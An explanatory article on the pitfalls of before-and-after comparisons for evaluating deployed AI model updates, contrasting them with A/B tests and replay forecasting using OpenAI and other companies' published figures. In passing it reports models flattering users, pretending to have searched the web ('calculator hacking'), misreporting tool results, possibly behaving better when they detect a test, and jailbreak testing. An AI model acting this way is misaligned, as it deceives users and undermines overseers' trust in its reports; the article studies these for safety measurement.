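# Pitfalls of before-and-after comparisons when judging deployed model updates

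## Updates, rollouts and the two ways of comparing versions

Analysts use a before-and-after comparison, which statisticians also call a pre-post comparison, to evaluate a change to an AI model that people already use. They take a measure, such as the share of answers that users rate well, and subtract its value before the release from its value after. This takes little extra work because the company already collects the figures. The main alternative is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the new or old version over the same period. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether the same release improved the model.

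Suppose a team updates its chatbot on a Monday. Users gave a thumbs-up to 70% of the answers they rated in the week before the update and 73% in the week after. The increase may have come from the update, but it may also have come from a different mix of users, easier questions, or another change the company made on the Wednesday. The team can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

### What counts as an update

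For measurement purposes, a model update is any change that alters the answers users get. New weights are the most obvious kind. OpenAI's dated change logs, *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT release notes*, contain examples of several others. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another kind, a change to the software around the models in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

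| What changes | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds | OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress better (3 October 2025) |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's words | OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational (22 January 2026) |
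| Default settings | Choices such as how long a model reasons before it answers | OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking (10 January 2026) |
| Routing | Software that picks which of several models answers a message | OpenAI stopped switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model automatically (11 December 2025) |
| Serving software | Programs that run the model and control what text reaches it | Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from idle Claude Code sessions (26 March 2026) |

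Users can't easily tell these apart. They see only the answer and attribute whatever shaped it to the model. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models behind a router when it launched in August 2025. The router broke for part of a day. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result.

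Routing also makes it unclear which model a user is judging. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a September 2025 note on Willison's blog (Willison, 2025) that OpenAI's router chooses a model for each message and can switch models mid-chat. OpenAI had announced that it would do this for some sensitive conversations regardless of which model the user had selected. A user's decision to return the next day may therefore reflect their experience with two models.

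Some updates are accidental. When OpenAI cut the standard thinking time in January 2026, it also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it than before. A team that checked its figures against a list of intended changes would have missed the mistake.

### From candidate to release

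OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an overly flattering GPT-4o update that April, sets out the usual path to release in some detail. Engineers test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into a single candidate. The candidate faces four kinds of check:

1. Offline evaluations run it on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.
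2. Experts inside the company spend time talking with it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated evaluations or A/B tests might miss.
3. Safety evaluations can block the release. As of May 2025 the blocking ones dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, on suicide for instance, while its tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress than to stop a launch. Potentially frontier models go through further tests for severe risks such as help with bioweapons.
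4. If the candidate still looks like an improvement, a small number of users get it in an A/B test, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

Only the fourth check shows how the candidate does with ordinary users on their own tasks. It is also the only one that puts those users at risk, so companies try to learn as much as they can beforehand. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, first tests its AI customer-service agents on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank's staff set a criterion in advance and send only the candidates that meet it to a live A/B test. In one round, they ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose among open-weight models, which would have been impractical with real customers.

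OpenAI has extended its release process since 2025. It promised to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and it planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers try the model early. Volunteers can describe what they notice, but their ratings are a poor guide to how everyone else would rate the model, since people who sign up to test new models are unlikely to be typical users. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more recent addition called replay, in which OpenAI feeds recorded conversations to the candidate model and examines its next answers.

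A release that passes the checks often goes out in a staged rollout, in which the company gives the update to a growing share of users and watches for trouble between steps. How the company picks the early users determines what it can learn at each step. If it picks them at random, the rollout works as an A/B test until the last step. OpenAI's publicly announced rollouts usually go by subscription plan instead. GPT-5.1 went to paying users first in November 2025. GPT-6 began reaching Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users on 7 October 2026, with Free and Go users to follow from the next day.

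People on different plans differed long before either release, so a gap on 7 October between the plans that had GPT-6 and those still waiting is weak evidence about the model. The plans also received different models, with GPT-6 Sol going to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and GPT-6 Luna going to Free and Go users. A company can, however, randomise within a plan without announcing it.

Monitoring continues after everyone has the update, and developers can roll back a bad one, returning users to an earlier version. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The new version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Rollbacks can take time to complete. The one for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 took about 24 hours, and OpenAI used an edited system prompt as a stopgap.

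### What companies measure in production

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give an approval rate, but only for the answers that users rated. In a side-by-side comparison, a user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The same person judges both answers at the same time, so a change in the user base from one week to the next cannot favour the newer version. But the choice covers only a single exchange, so it doesn't show what the model is like to use for a month.

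Users may also prefer an update even when its developer can't fully explain what changed. In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, according to "experiment results and qualitative feedback", but said it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. Sometimes developers hope to find no preference. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that users in internal testing had no meaningful preference between answers with and without a new safety feature, and took this as evidence that everyday chats had stayed much the same.

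Other measures track user behavior, such as the return rate, which is the share of users who come back within a set time, and the number of daily active users. The Decoder, citing WIRED, called daily active users a key measure of success at OpenAI. According to WIRED's source, the GPT-5 router had reduced that number because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. Shortly after launch, Altman had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%. If both accounts are right, the same change increased the use of reasoning models and reduced the number of daily active users.

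Complaints can point to faults that no dashboard tracks, but their volume is hard to interpret because it rises and falls anyway. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing reports that Claude Code had got worse from normal variation in feedback, but the complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026).

To measure behaviour that users may not notice, companies use a grading model, a language model instructed to read each conversation and label whether a given behaviour occurs in it. They then calculate the share of conversations that get the label. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used GPT-5 Thinking to grade ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4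 did this at a rate of about 35 per 100,000, and few users would have known to press thumbs-down. Such rates can be compared over time only if the grader stays the same, so the researchers fixed its instructions before the release and used the same ones afterwards.

Products with a narrower purpose have their own measures. Nubank tracks the share of sessions in which customers finish their business without asking for a human. It also tracks a survey score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of detractors. When the bank replaced the model behind its card-management agent, an A/B test showed that the share of sessions completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in the survey score. Whether the update worked therefore depends on which measure is used.

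### The missing number

Whatever the measure, the effect of an update is a difference between two outcomes, and the company only ever sees one of them for any given user in any given week. Write Y(1) for the outcome with the update and Y(0) for the outcome without it. For the Monday release, the effect on approval in the week after is

effect = Y(1, this week) − Y(0, this week).

The team knows that Y(1, this week) is 73%, but not Y(0, this week), the approval the old version would have received from the same users over the same seven days. This unknown value is the counterfactual, and the methods for judging an update differ mainly in how they estimate it.

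A before-and-after comparison uses last week's figure. It computes Y(1, this week) − Y(0, last week), and a little rearranging shows what that contains:

before-and-after difference = effect + [Y(0, this week) − Y(0, last week)].

The bracketed term is how much approval would have changed if the team had shipped nothing. If the old version would have scored 72% this week, the update added one point, not three. If it would have scored 74%, the update left approval one point lower than it would have been, even though approval rose from 70% to 73%. Collecting more ratings makes the 70% and 73% estimates more precise but doesn't change the bracketed term.

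An A/B test estimates the counterfactual from users in the same week. The company randomly assigns users to two groups, or arms. One arm gets the update, and the control arm keeps the old version. The control arm's approval this week is an estimate of Y(0, this week). Events outside the experiment affect both arms alike, so they cancel out when one arm's approval is subtracted from the other's.

Chance can still put more of the easily pleased users in one arm, but that error shrinks as the arms grow, and the team can calculate its likely size. With 10,000 independent ratings in each arm and approval near 72%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, which is too large to detect a one-point effect reliably. With 100,000 ratings in each arm, the margin falls to about 0.4 points.

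Microsoft's *A/B Testing and Covid-19* describes a case from early March 2020 involving an ordinary software feature rather than an AI model. After the feature was released, a measure of user engagement fell steadily, and anyone comparing engagement before and after would have blamed the feature. But the team had released it through an A/B test, which showed that the difference in engagement between people with the feature and people who still had the old version was indistinguishable from zero. People's working lives were changing in the pandemic, and rolling the feature back would not have reversed the decline.

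AI companies publish figures that look like before-and-after comparisons. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut by 65% the rate of answers that fell short of its guidelines in mental-health conversations, based on recent production traffic and relative to the 15 August version. It mentioned no control arm. Over the same months, OpenAI had also rerouted sensitive conversations to other models and expanded access to crisis hotlines. It cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones as its tools evolved.

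The same post also reports a comparison that avoids the drift problem. On a fixed set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, automated grading rated 92% of the new model's answers compliant, against 27% for the previous GPT-5. Both versions were tested on the same conversations, so a change in users cannot explain the gap. However, OpenAI chose those conversations to be hard, so the gap cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary traffic. The evidence that the update helped is strong, but the 65% figure is much less certain.

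Williams and colleagues at OpenAI later examined how far such rates drift without a new model. For the median kind of misbehaviour, they found more variation within a single deployment than between one deployment and the next. Edits to the system prompt and other adjustments account for an unknown part of the variation within a deployment. The largest changes, however, were bigger between deployments than within them. A before-and-after figure is therefore more believable when the change is very large, because a change of ordinary size could easily have happened without a new model.

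## What else changes between the before and the after

The change that a measure would have shown without the update has several sources, which add up:

before-and-after difference = effect of the update + season and outside events + change in who uses the product and for what + regression to the mean + other releases in the same window + change in measurement.

Each of the last five terms can be positive or negative. They can also cancel out a real change, so a harmful update released in a good week may appear to have had no effect.

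Most of the list goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell and the statistician Julian Stanley. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), they criticised studies that tested a group, treated it and tested it again with no comparison group. They called outside events "history", changes in instruments or scorers "instrumentation", and the rebound from extreme scores "statistical regression". They also named "maturation", the changes in people as time passes, and "mortality", the loss of people who drop out between the tests. With chatbots, users who learn to write better prompts get better answers from the same model, and if the least satisfied users leave, the approval rate goes up.

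### Season and outside events

Suppose a chatbot's approval rate is 68% on weekdays, when people use it for work, and 76% on weekends. The team releases an update on a Friday morning and compares the three days before with the three days after. If people rate the same number of answers each day, approval averages 68% before the update and 73.3% after it. An update with no effect would therefore seem to raise approval by more than five points, or to lower it by the same amount if the team released it on a Monday morning.

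Comparing whole weeks accounts for differences between days of the week, but not for longer cycles such as school terms and holidays. A chatbot that students use for homework has different users and questions in July than in October. The team could look at the same weeks a year earlier, but few AI products have stayed similar enough for a fair comparison.

Outside events don't repeat on a schedule, and one event can push two products in opposite directions. Microsoft observed that time spent in Teams, its workplace chat and meeting program, rose substantially in the spring of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, while requests for directions in its Maps service had probably fallen. Comparing usage before and after an update released in those weeks would have made the update look good in Teams and bad in Maps, whatever its actual effect.

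Such effects can be very large. The economist Craig Garthwaite studied endorsements by Oprah Winfrey's book club, using sales data covering about 75% of the US book market. Sales of an endorsed book peaked at about 6,000% above normal in the week after the endorsement, then declined smoothly but were still significantly raised more than half a year later. If a publisher had changed the book's cover in the same week, a before-and-after comparison would have credited the new cover with a huge increase in sales, and waiting a few months would not have corrected the error. The endorsements also hurt other books, enough to reduce total sales of adult fiction, according to *You Get a Book! Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements* (2012). Similarly, when a rival launches a popular model, an AI company's usage may fall even if the company improved its own model that week.

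Publicity around a launch can bring in curious newcomers, who may ask different things from regular users and judge the answers differently. Ronny Kohavi (2009), then head of Microsoft's experimentation platform, pointed out in a tutorial that launch events sometimes rule out a controlled experiment because journalists need to see the new version. A company may therefore have to judge its most publicised releases by before-and-after comparison, in the weeks when that comparison is least reliable.

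To gauge how much season and events matter, a team can compute the same difference between pairs of weeks in which the company released nothing. If approval moves by two points between such weeks, a rise of three points after a release is weak evidence that the release caused it. Kohavi recommends a similar check for experiments, an "A/A test", in which both arms get the same version and the team confirms that differences appear no more often than chance would produce. With a long enough record, the team can also use a statistical model to estimate the regular pattern and subtract it.

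### Who uses the product, and for what

The overall approval rate is an average across groups of users, so it can change when the groups' relative sizes change. Suppose a chatbot's work users approve 70% of its answers and its personal users approve 90%. If an update makes the answers slightly worse for everyone in a month when personal use grows quickly, the overall approval rate can still rise.

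| | Work users | Personal users | Work/personal mix | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 90% | 60/40 | 78% |
| After | 69% | 89% | 40/60 | 81% |

Approval fell by one point in both groups but rose by three points overall, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If the mix had stayed at 60/40, overall approval would have been 0.6 × 69 + 0.4 × 89 = 77%, one point lower than before. But 20% of the ratings shifted from a group that approves 69% of the time to a group that approves 89% of the time, which added 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, for a net change of −1 + 4 = +3.

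A shift of this size has happened in ChatGPT, though over a year rather than a month. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of all messages in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025. With the 20-point gap in the example, that would have raised approval by about 3.4 points over the year with no change to the model, but by less than a tenth of a point in a single week. A gradual shift in the mix is therefore a minor worry when the two periods are adjacent weeks and a serious one when they are a season apart. The paper attributed the growth mainly to existing users changing what they did with ChatGPT, rather than to new users, so restricting the comparison to long-standing users would not have removed most of the shift.

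The direction of the bias depends on which group is growing. Every update looks better than it is if personal users are easier to please and their share is rising, or worse if the product is spreading among professionals with harder tasks. Breaking the figure down by group shows the problem, and reweighting to the old mix, as in the calculation above, corrects it. Both methods work only for groups the company records. A team that knows each user's country and subscription plan may not know whether a question came from a pupil or a teacher.

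Reweighting can also remove part of the update's effect. If work users left because the update was worse for them, the change in the mix is a result of the update. The team should then track the number of users in each group as well as their approval.

An update can change the mix of events even when the users stay the same, and an A/B test doesn't prevent this. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page that made links open in a new tab. The page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, although the change was one line of code, and the number of page loads fell by 7.8%. People had been returning to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's stored copy. With links opening in a new tab, the home page stayed open, so those quick reloads dropped out of the average. Similarly, if an update made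 users less likely to rate mediocre answers, a chatbot's approval rate could rise even though its answers stayed the same.

### Regression to the mean

Companies often release updates because something looks wrong. Suppose weekly approval averages 70% and moves up and down by a point or two for no lasting reason. One week it falls to 67%. Engineers find a plausible cause and release a fix, and approval returns to 70% the next week. The fix appears to have added three points, but approval might have recovered without it.

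Statisticians call this regression to the mean: after an unusually extreme value, the next one is likely to be closer to average. For a measure with no trend, the expected recovery is roughly

(1 − r) × (average − bad week's value),

where r is the correlation between one week and the next when nobody changes anything. If a bad week tells you nothing about the following one, r is 0 and approval should recover by the full three points on its own. If r is 0.5, it should recover by 1.5 points. If r is close to 1, low approval persists, and a quick recovery after the fix is much better evidence that the fix worked.

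The bias favours any update released in response to bad figures, including a rollback, and counts against one that happens to follow an unusually good week. The team can reduce it by averaging many earlier weeks for the "before" figure, so that the week that prompted the release has little influence. It can also check how fast approval recovered after earlier bad weeks that nobody responded to.

A related error affects fixed sets of test questions. Two equally good models might each fail on 10% of conversations, with their failures overlapping only by chance. If a team collects the old model's failures and tests both models on them, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it always favours the new model. OpenAI acknowledges the effect in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a test of resistance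 to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Two older models refused less often than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said was expected because the attacks had been designed to defeat earlier models.

OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy help show how much selection matters. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August update to a system card, describes tests on three sets of prompts: prompts from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors, prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If selection had produced much of the improvement, the gain should have been largest on the flagged conversations. Instead, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by roughly 30% on both the flagged and the representative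 prompts, so selection probably explains little of either model's improvement.

### Other releases in the same window

A company with many engineering teams rarely changes one thing at a time. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave Free and Go users of ChatGPT a new default model. It also gave Plus and Pro users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and a slider for choosing how much effort the model puts into an answer. A change in approval among Plus users that week would reflect both the updated model and the slider.

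The other releases can make the update look worse, even though every team is trying to improve the product. Kohavi reported that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft made a statistically significant improvement, a third made no significant difference and a third made things worse. Changes with no visible feature can matter too. Amazon lost 1% of revenue when it slowed its pages by 100 to 250 milliseconds. A chatbot's approval could therefore fall because another team had moved the model to slower servers.

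A deployment log shows which changes overlapped only if it is complete, including other teams' work and accidental changes such as the lowered thinking time that OpenAI took weeks to correct in early 2026. Even then, it can't show how much of the effect each change caused. According to Microsoft's guidance, the effects of changes released simultaneously can't be separated unless each change has its own A/B test. Spacing the releases out helps a before-and-after comparison somewhat, but leaves less time to measure each one.

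### Changed measurement

The measure can also change between the two periods. A company might revise its grading model's instructions, replace that model with a newer one, or redefine what counts as a violation. If this happens around the release date, the resulting change in scores looks like an effect of the release. A stricter grader, for example, makes the update look worse than it is.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), one of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with new models, the company merged its "harassment" and "hate" tests into one and renamed its "violence" category "gore". Someone following the "hate" score from card to card would be comparing two different tests. In its August update, OpenAI warned that policies, graders and datasets all change over time, so readers should not generally compare scores from earlier cards with the new ones. It deals with this by retesting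 the older models and printing all the scores in one table. A small discrepancy remains, because the retested model may be a later version than the one OpenAI originally launched.

Errors in running a test have the same effect. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores on 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Until then, any difference between Astra's published health scores and its predecessor's partly reflected that mistake.

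The update can also change the share of usage records that reach the company, which Dmitriev and colleagues call telemetry loss bias. In an experiment they give as an example, Skype changed how its iPhone app received notifications. Several measures of calls moved strongly, including the share of attempted calls that connected, although the change had nothing to do with calls.

The best check for a changed grader is to keep a sample of conversations from before the release and regrade it with the current grader. If the scores change, the difference comes from the grader. Keeping the grader fixed, as Williams and colleagues did, avoids the problem but also preserves the grader's mistakes. Companies that keep improving their methods lose some ability to compare new results with earlier ones. OpenAI had published forecasts of how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave, but by the time it wanted to check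 them against production, it had changed its methods so much that it judged a fair check infeasible.

### Two comparisons published by OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI published two similar-looking sets of figures about safety in real ChatGPT traffic, based on different methods. In August, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI took a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, which ran the two models side by side rather than one after the other. Season, publicity and changes in the user base therefore affected both models alike.

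The result also agrees with a test on a fixed set of messages, where the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new model. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes a large improvement very likely.

The choice of grader remains a concern. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward based on a sycophancy score. If the grader that counted sycophantic answers resembled the one that supplied the reward, the model may have learned to avoid the sycophancy the grader detects more than the sycophancy it misses. An A/B test can't correct that, because the grader makes the same mistakes in both arms. OpenAI called the figures preliminary. It reported only relative falls, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was to begin with.

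OpenAI's October 2025 figures extend the mental-health comparison described earlier to self-harm and emotional reliance. For both, OpenAI compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5 on production traffic and ran fixed tests. It also estimated how often each kind of conversation occurs and had clinicians compare the new model with GPT-4o.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired answers in production | Undesired answers on the fixed test, previous and new GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o |
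|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or other severe mental health symptoms | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 73% and 8% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 23% and 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% and 3% | 42% |

(In the top row, the two shares cover only possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania.)

Several changes could have contributed to the production figures. OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations during the period. It announced the rerouting on 2 September, along with parental controls, and had begun testing it by late September, according to Turley's note on Willison's blog. The updated model followed on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI credits the 65% fall for self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together. The people having these conversations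 may also have changed, since the period ran from the summer holidays into the school term in much of the world.

Because these conversations are rare, the figures depend heavily on how OpenAI finds them. The company said it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the relevant conversations. Suppose that in a million messages, 100 come from people in a real crisis, and the model answers 20 of those badly. The detector finds all 100, but it also mistakenly flags 100 harmless messages that the model answers well. The measured failure rate is 20 in 200, or 10%. If engineers then loosen the detector so that it flags 300 harmless messages, the rate halves to 20 in 400, or 5%, even though neither the users nor the model has changed. OpenAI did not report such a change between August and October, but it did say that small differences in measurement could have a significant impact on its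 figures.

The fixed tests avoid these problems but probably exaggerate the gain, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Undesired answers fell by 89% on the mental health test, compared with 65% in production, and by 94% on the emotional reliance test, compared with about 80% in production. The self-harm figures are close, at 61% on the test and 65% in production. The clinicians used a different baseline and agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. Still, all three methods found fewer undesired answers in all three kinds of conversation.

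OpenAI could have removed most of the doubt about the production figures with an A/B test, and the following month it tried one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports on the same three areas, measured during A/B tests of the two new models. Of the six results, the only one with high statistical confidence was that GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance. The other five estimates were too uncertain to show whether anything had changed, because the tests were small and undesired answers are rare. OpenAI planned to keep measuring after launch, when far more conversations would make the estimates precise but there would no longer be a control group.

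Later cards rely more on forecasts made before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses replay to estimate rates of misbehaviour, and cautions that both the traffic and OpenAI's evaluation methods drift over time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran the old and new models through the same procedure and compared the results, so that peculiarities of the procedure would affect both. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol answers would violate its harassment policy.

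### When a before-and-after comparison is good enough

Some effects are too large and sudden for other changes to explain. Suppose an app has crashed in about 1 of every 10,000 sessions for six months, and the weekly rate has never exceeded 1.5 in 10,000. Within an hour of an update, the rate rises to 9 in 10,000. After a few quick checks, the team can be fairly sure that the update caused the increase.

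Seasonal patterns would have shown up during the six months, and they rarely change a rate within an hour. A change in the user mix can't move the average outside the range of the groups' own rates, so if the app crashed in only 3 of every 10,000 sessions even on the oldest phones, more users with old phones couldn't raise the overall rate to 9. Regression to the mean is irrelevant because the team didn't release the update in response to the crash rate. It remains to check whether another team released something in the same hour and whether the update changed how the app records crashes.

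Approval ratings and rates of misbehaviour rarely meet these conditions. They drift from week to week and depend on graders or on who chooses to rate, and most updates change them only slightly. The October 2025 figures show large falls, but the changes behind them were spread over weeks and the conversations were hard to detect consistently. OpenAI is similarly cautious with its forecasts. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, it used them mainly to check for substantial deterioration, because its earlier research had shown that they could predict whether there would be a very large increase.

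Large effects are also the easiest to find in an experiment. The number of users an A/B test needs grows with the square of the precision required, so by Kohavi's calculation, detecting a 0.1% difference takes 10,000 times as many users as detecting a 10% difference. Kohavi advises starting a test with 0.1% of users and expanding it only if nothing is seriously wrong. For an app with ten million sessions a day, that would be 10,000 sessions, with about one crash a day under the old version and nine under the new. The team could have found the fault within a day or two, while 99.9% of users still had the old version.

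## Replaying past conversations through the new model before release

In replay, the company takes conversations that users had with the old model, deletes the last answer from each, and has the new model write a replacement. A grading model reads the new answers and counts how many contain each kind of misbehaviour. No user sees these answers, whereas even an A/B test on 0.1% of users exposes some of them to a faulty update.

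Suppose a user asked ChatGPT in January for papers about sleep, got a list, and then asked for a summary of the second paper. In a replay, the new model receives the first request, the old model's list and the follow-up request, then writes the summary. If the company also has the old model write a fresh summary, both models answer the same user with the same history, so season, publicity and changes in the user base can't explain a difference between their answers. In the earlier notation, replay gives both Y(1) and Y(0) for each conversation, whereas an A/B test gives only one of them for each user. The drawback is that each outcome is a single answer to a past question.

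### From recorded chats to a checked forecast

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment that resembles the real product, including tools such as a web browser.
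3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and record the share of answers that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

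The first step of replay picks conversations at random, while most safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty. Because the sample is random, the flagged share estimates the rate in ordinary use.

Replay is also harder for models to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, standard tests will make it look safer than it is.

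### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Its 20 categories of misbehaviour ranged from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and chats with file attachments. The measured rates may not hold for the conversations they excluded.

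The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but they preregistered those for GPT-5.4, filing the forecasts and the scoring method in advance. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April. People were already using GPT-5.4 by then, but nobody on the team looked at the data they would use to check the forecasts until the next day.

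The researchers first checked whether replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7.

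Three of the five cases that only replay got right concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, replay got 9 out of 10 cases right and the challenging prompts got 7. The extremism rates are also very uncertain. GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 corresponds to about four answers in the sample. Replay probably predicts direction better, but 13 cases are too few to tell by how much.

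Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5 times, so for a behaviour that really occurs in 10 of 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger, as these GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues show:

| Behaviour (rate per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
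| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

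### Why assuming no change did as well

The main preregistered hypothesis was that replay would be more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The data didn't support it. Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score for each category was

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

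where N is the number of real answers graded, K is the number flagged and p is the forecast rate. A lower loss is better. For rare behaviours, the same proportional error costs about ten times as much in a category that is ten times as common, so a few common categories largely decide the average.

Fabricated facts, the most common category, lowered replay's overall result more than any other. Replay would have come out ahead without that category, and much further behind without misreported tool results. The test therefore shows that replay wasn't reliably better for this release, but not that the two methods are equally good in general.

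Williams and colleagues give two reasons. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so assuming no change was often close to the truth. The simulation also had its own bias, which reduced its accuracy most where the real rate barely changed. Replay came closer to the real rate than the old rate did in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in 8 of the 11 where it changed by more. A team can't use this to choose between the methods, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change.

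Replaying the old model too can reduce the bias. In the harassment category, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. Someone who compared 36.5 with 56.0 would have expected harassment to fall by a third, but the two simulated rates were almost the same. Scaling GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the simulated rates gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4.

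This correction works only if the simulation distorts both models' rates by a similar factor. For sexual content, it would have lowered the forecast from 92 to about 81, further from the actual rate of 110.

### Flaws in the simulation and changes in the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed since the company recorded them. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a further replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered again in its own recent conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any gap between the simulated and real rates came from the simulation. They then compared this replay with the original one, in which GPT-5.4 had answered in GPT-5.2's conversations. Only the conversations differed between those two. The total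 error is the product of the two parts:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay on old conversations ÷ replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations ÷ actual rate).

A forecast can be exactly right because its errors cancel, as when using old conversations halves the estimate and the simulation doubles it.

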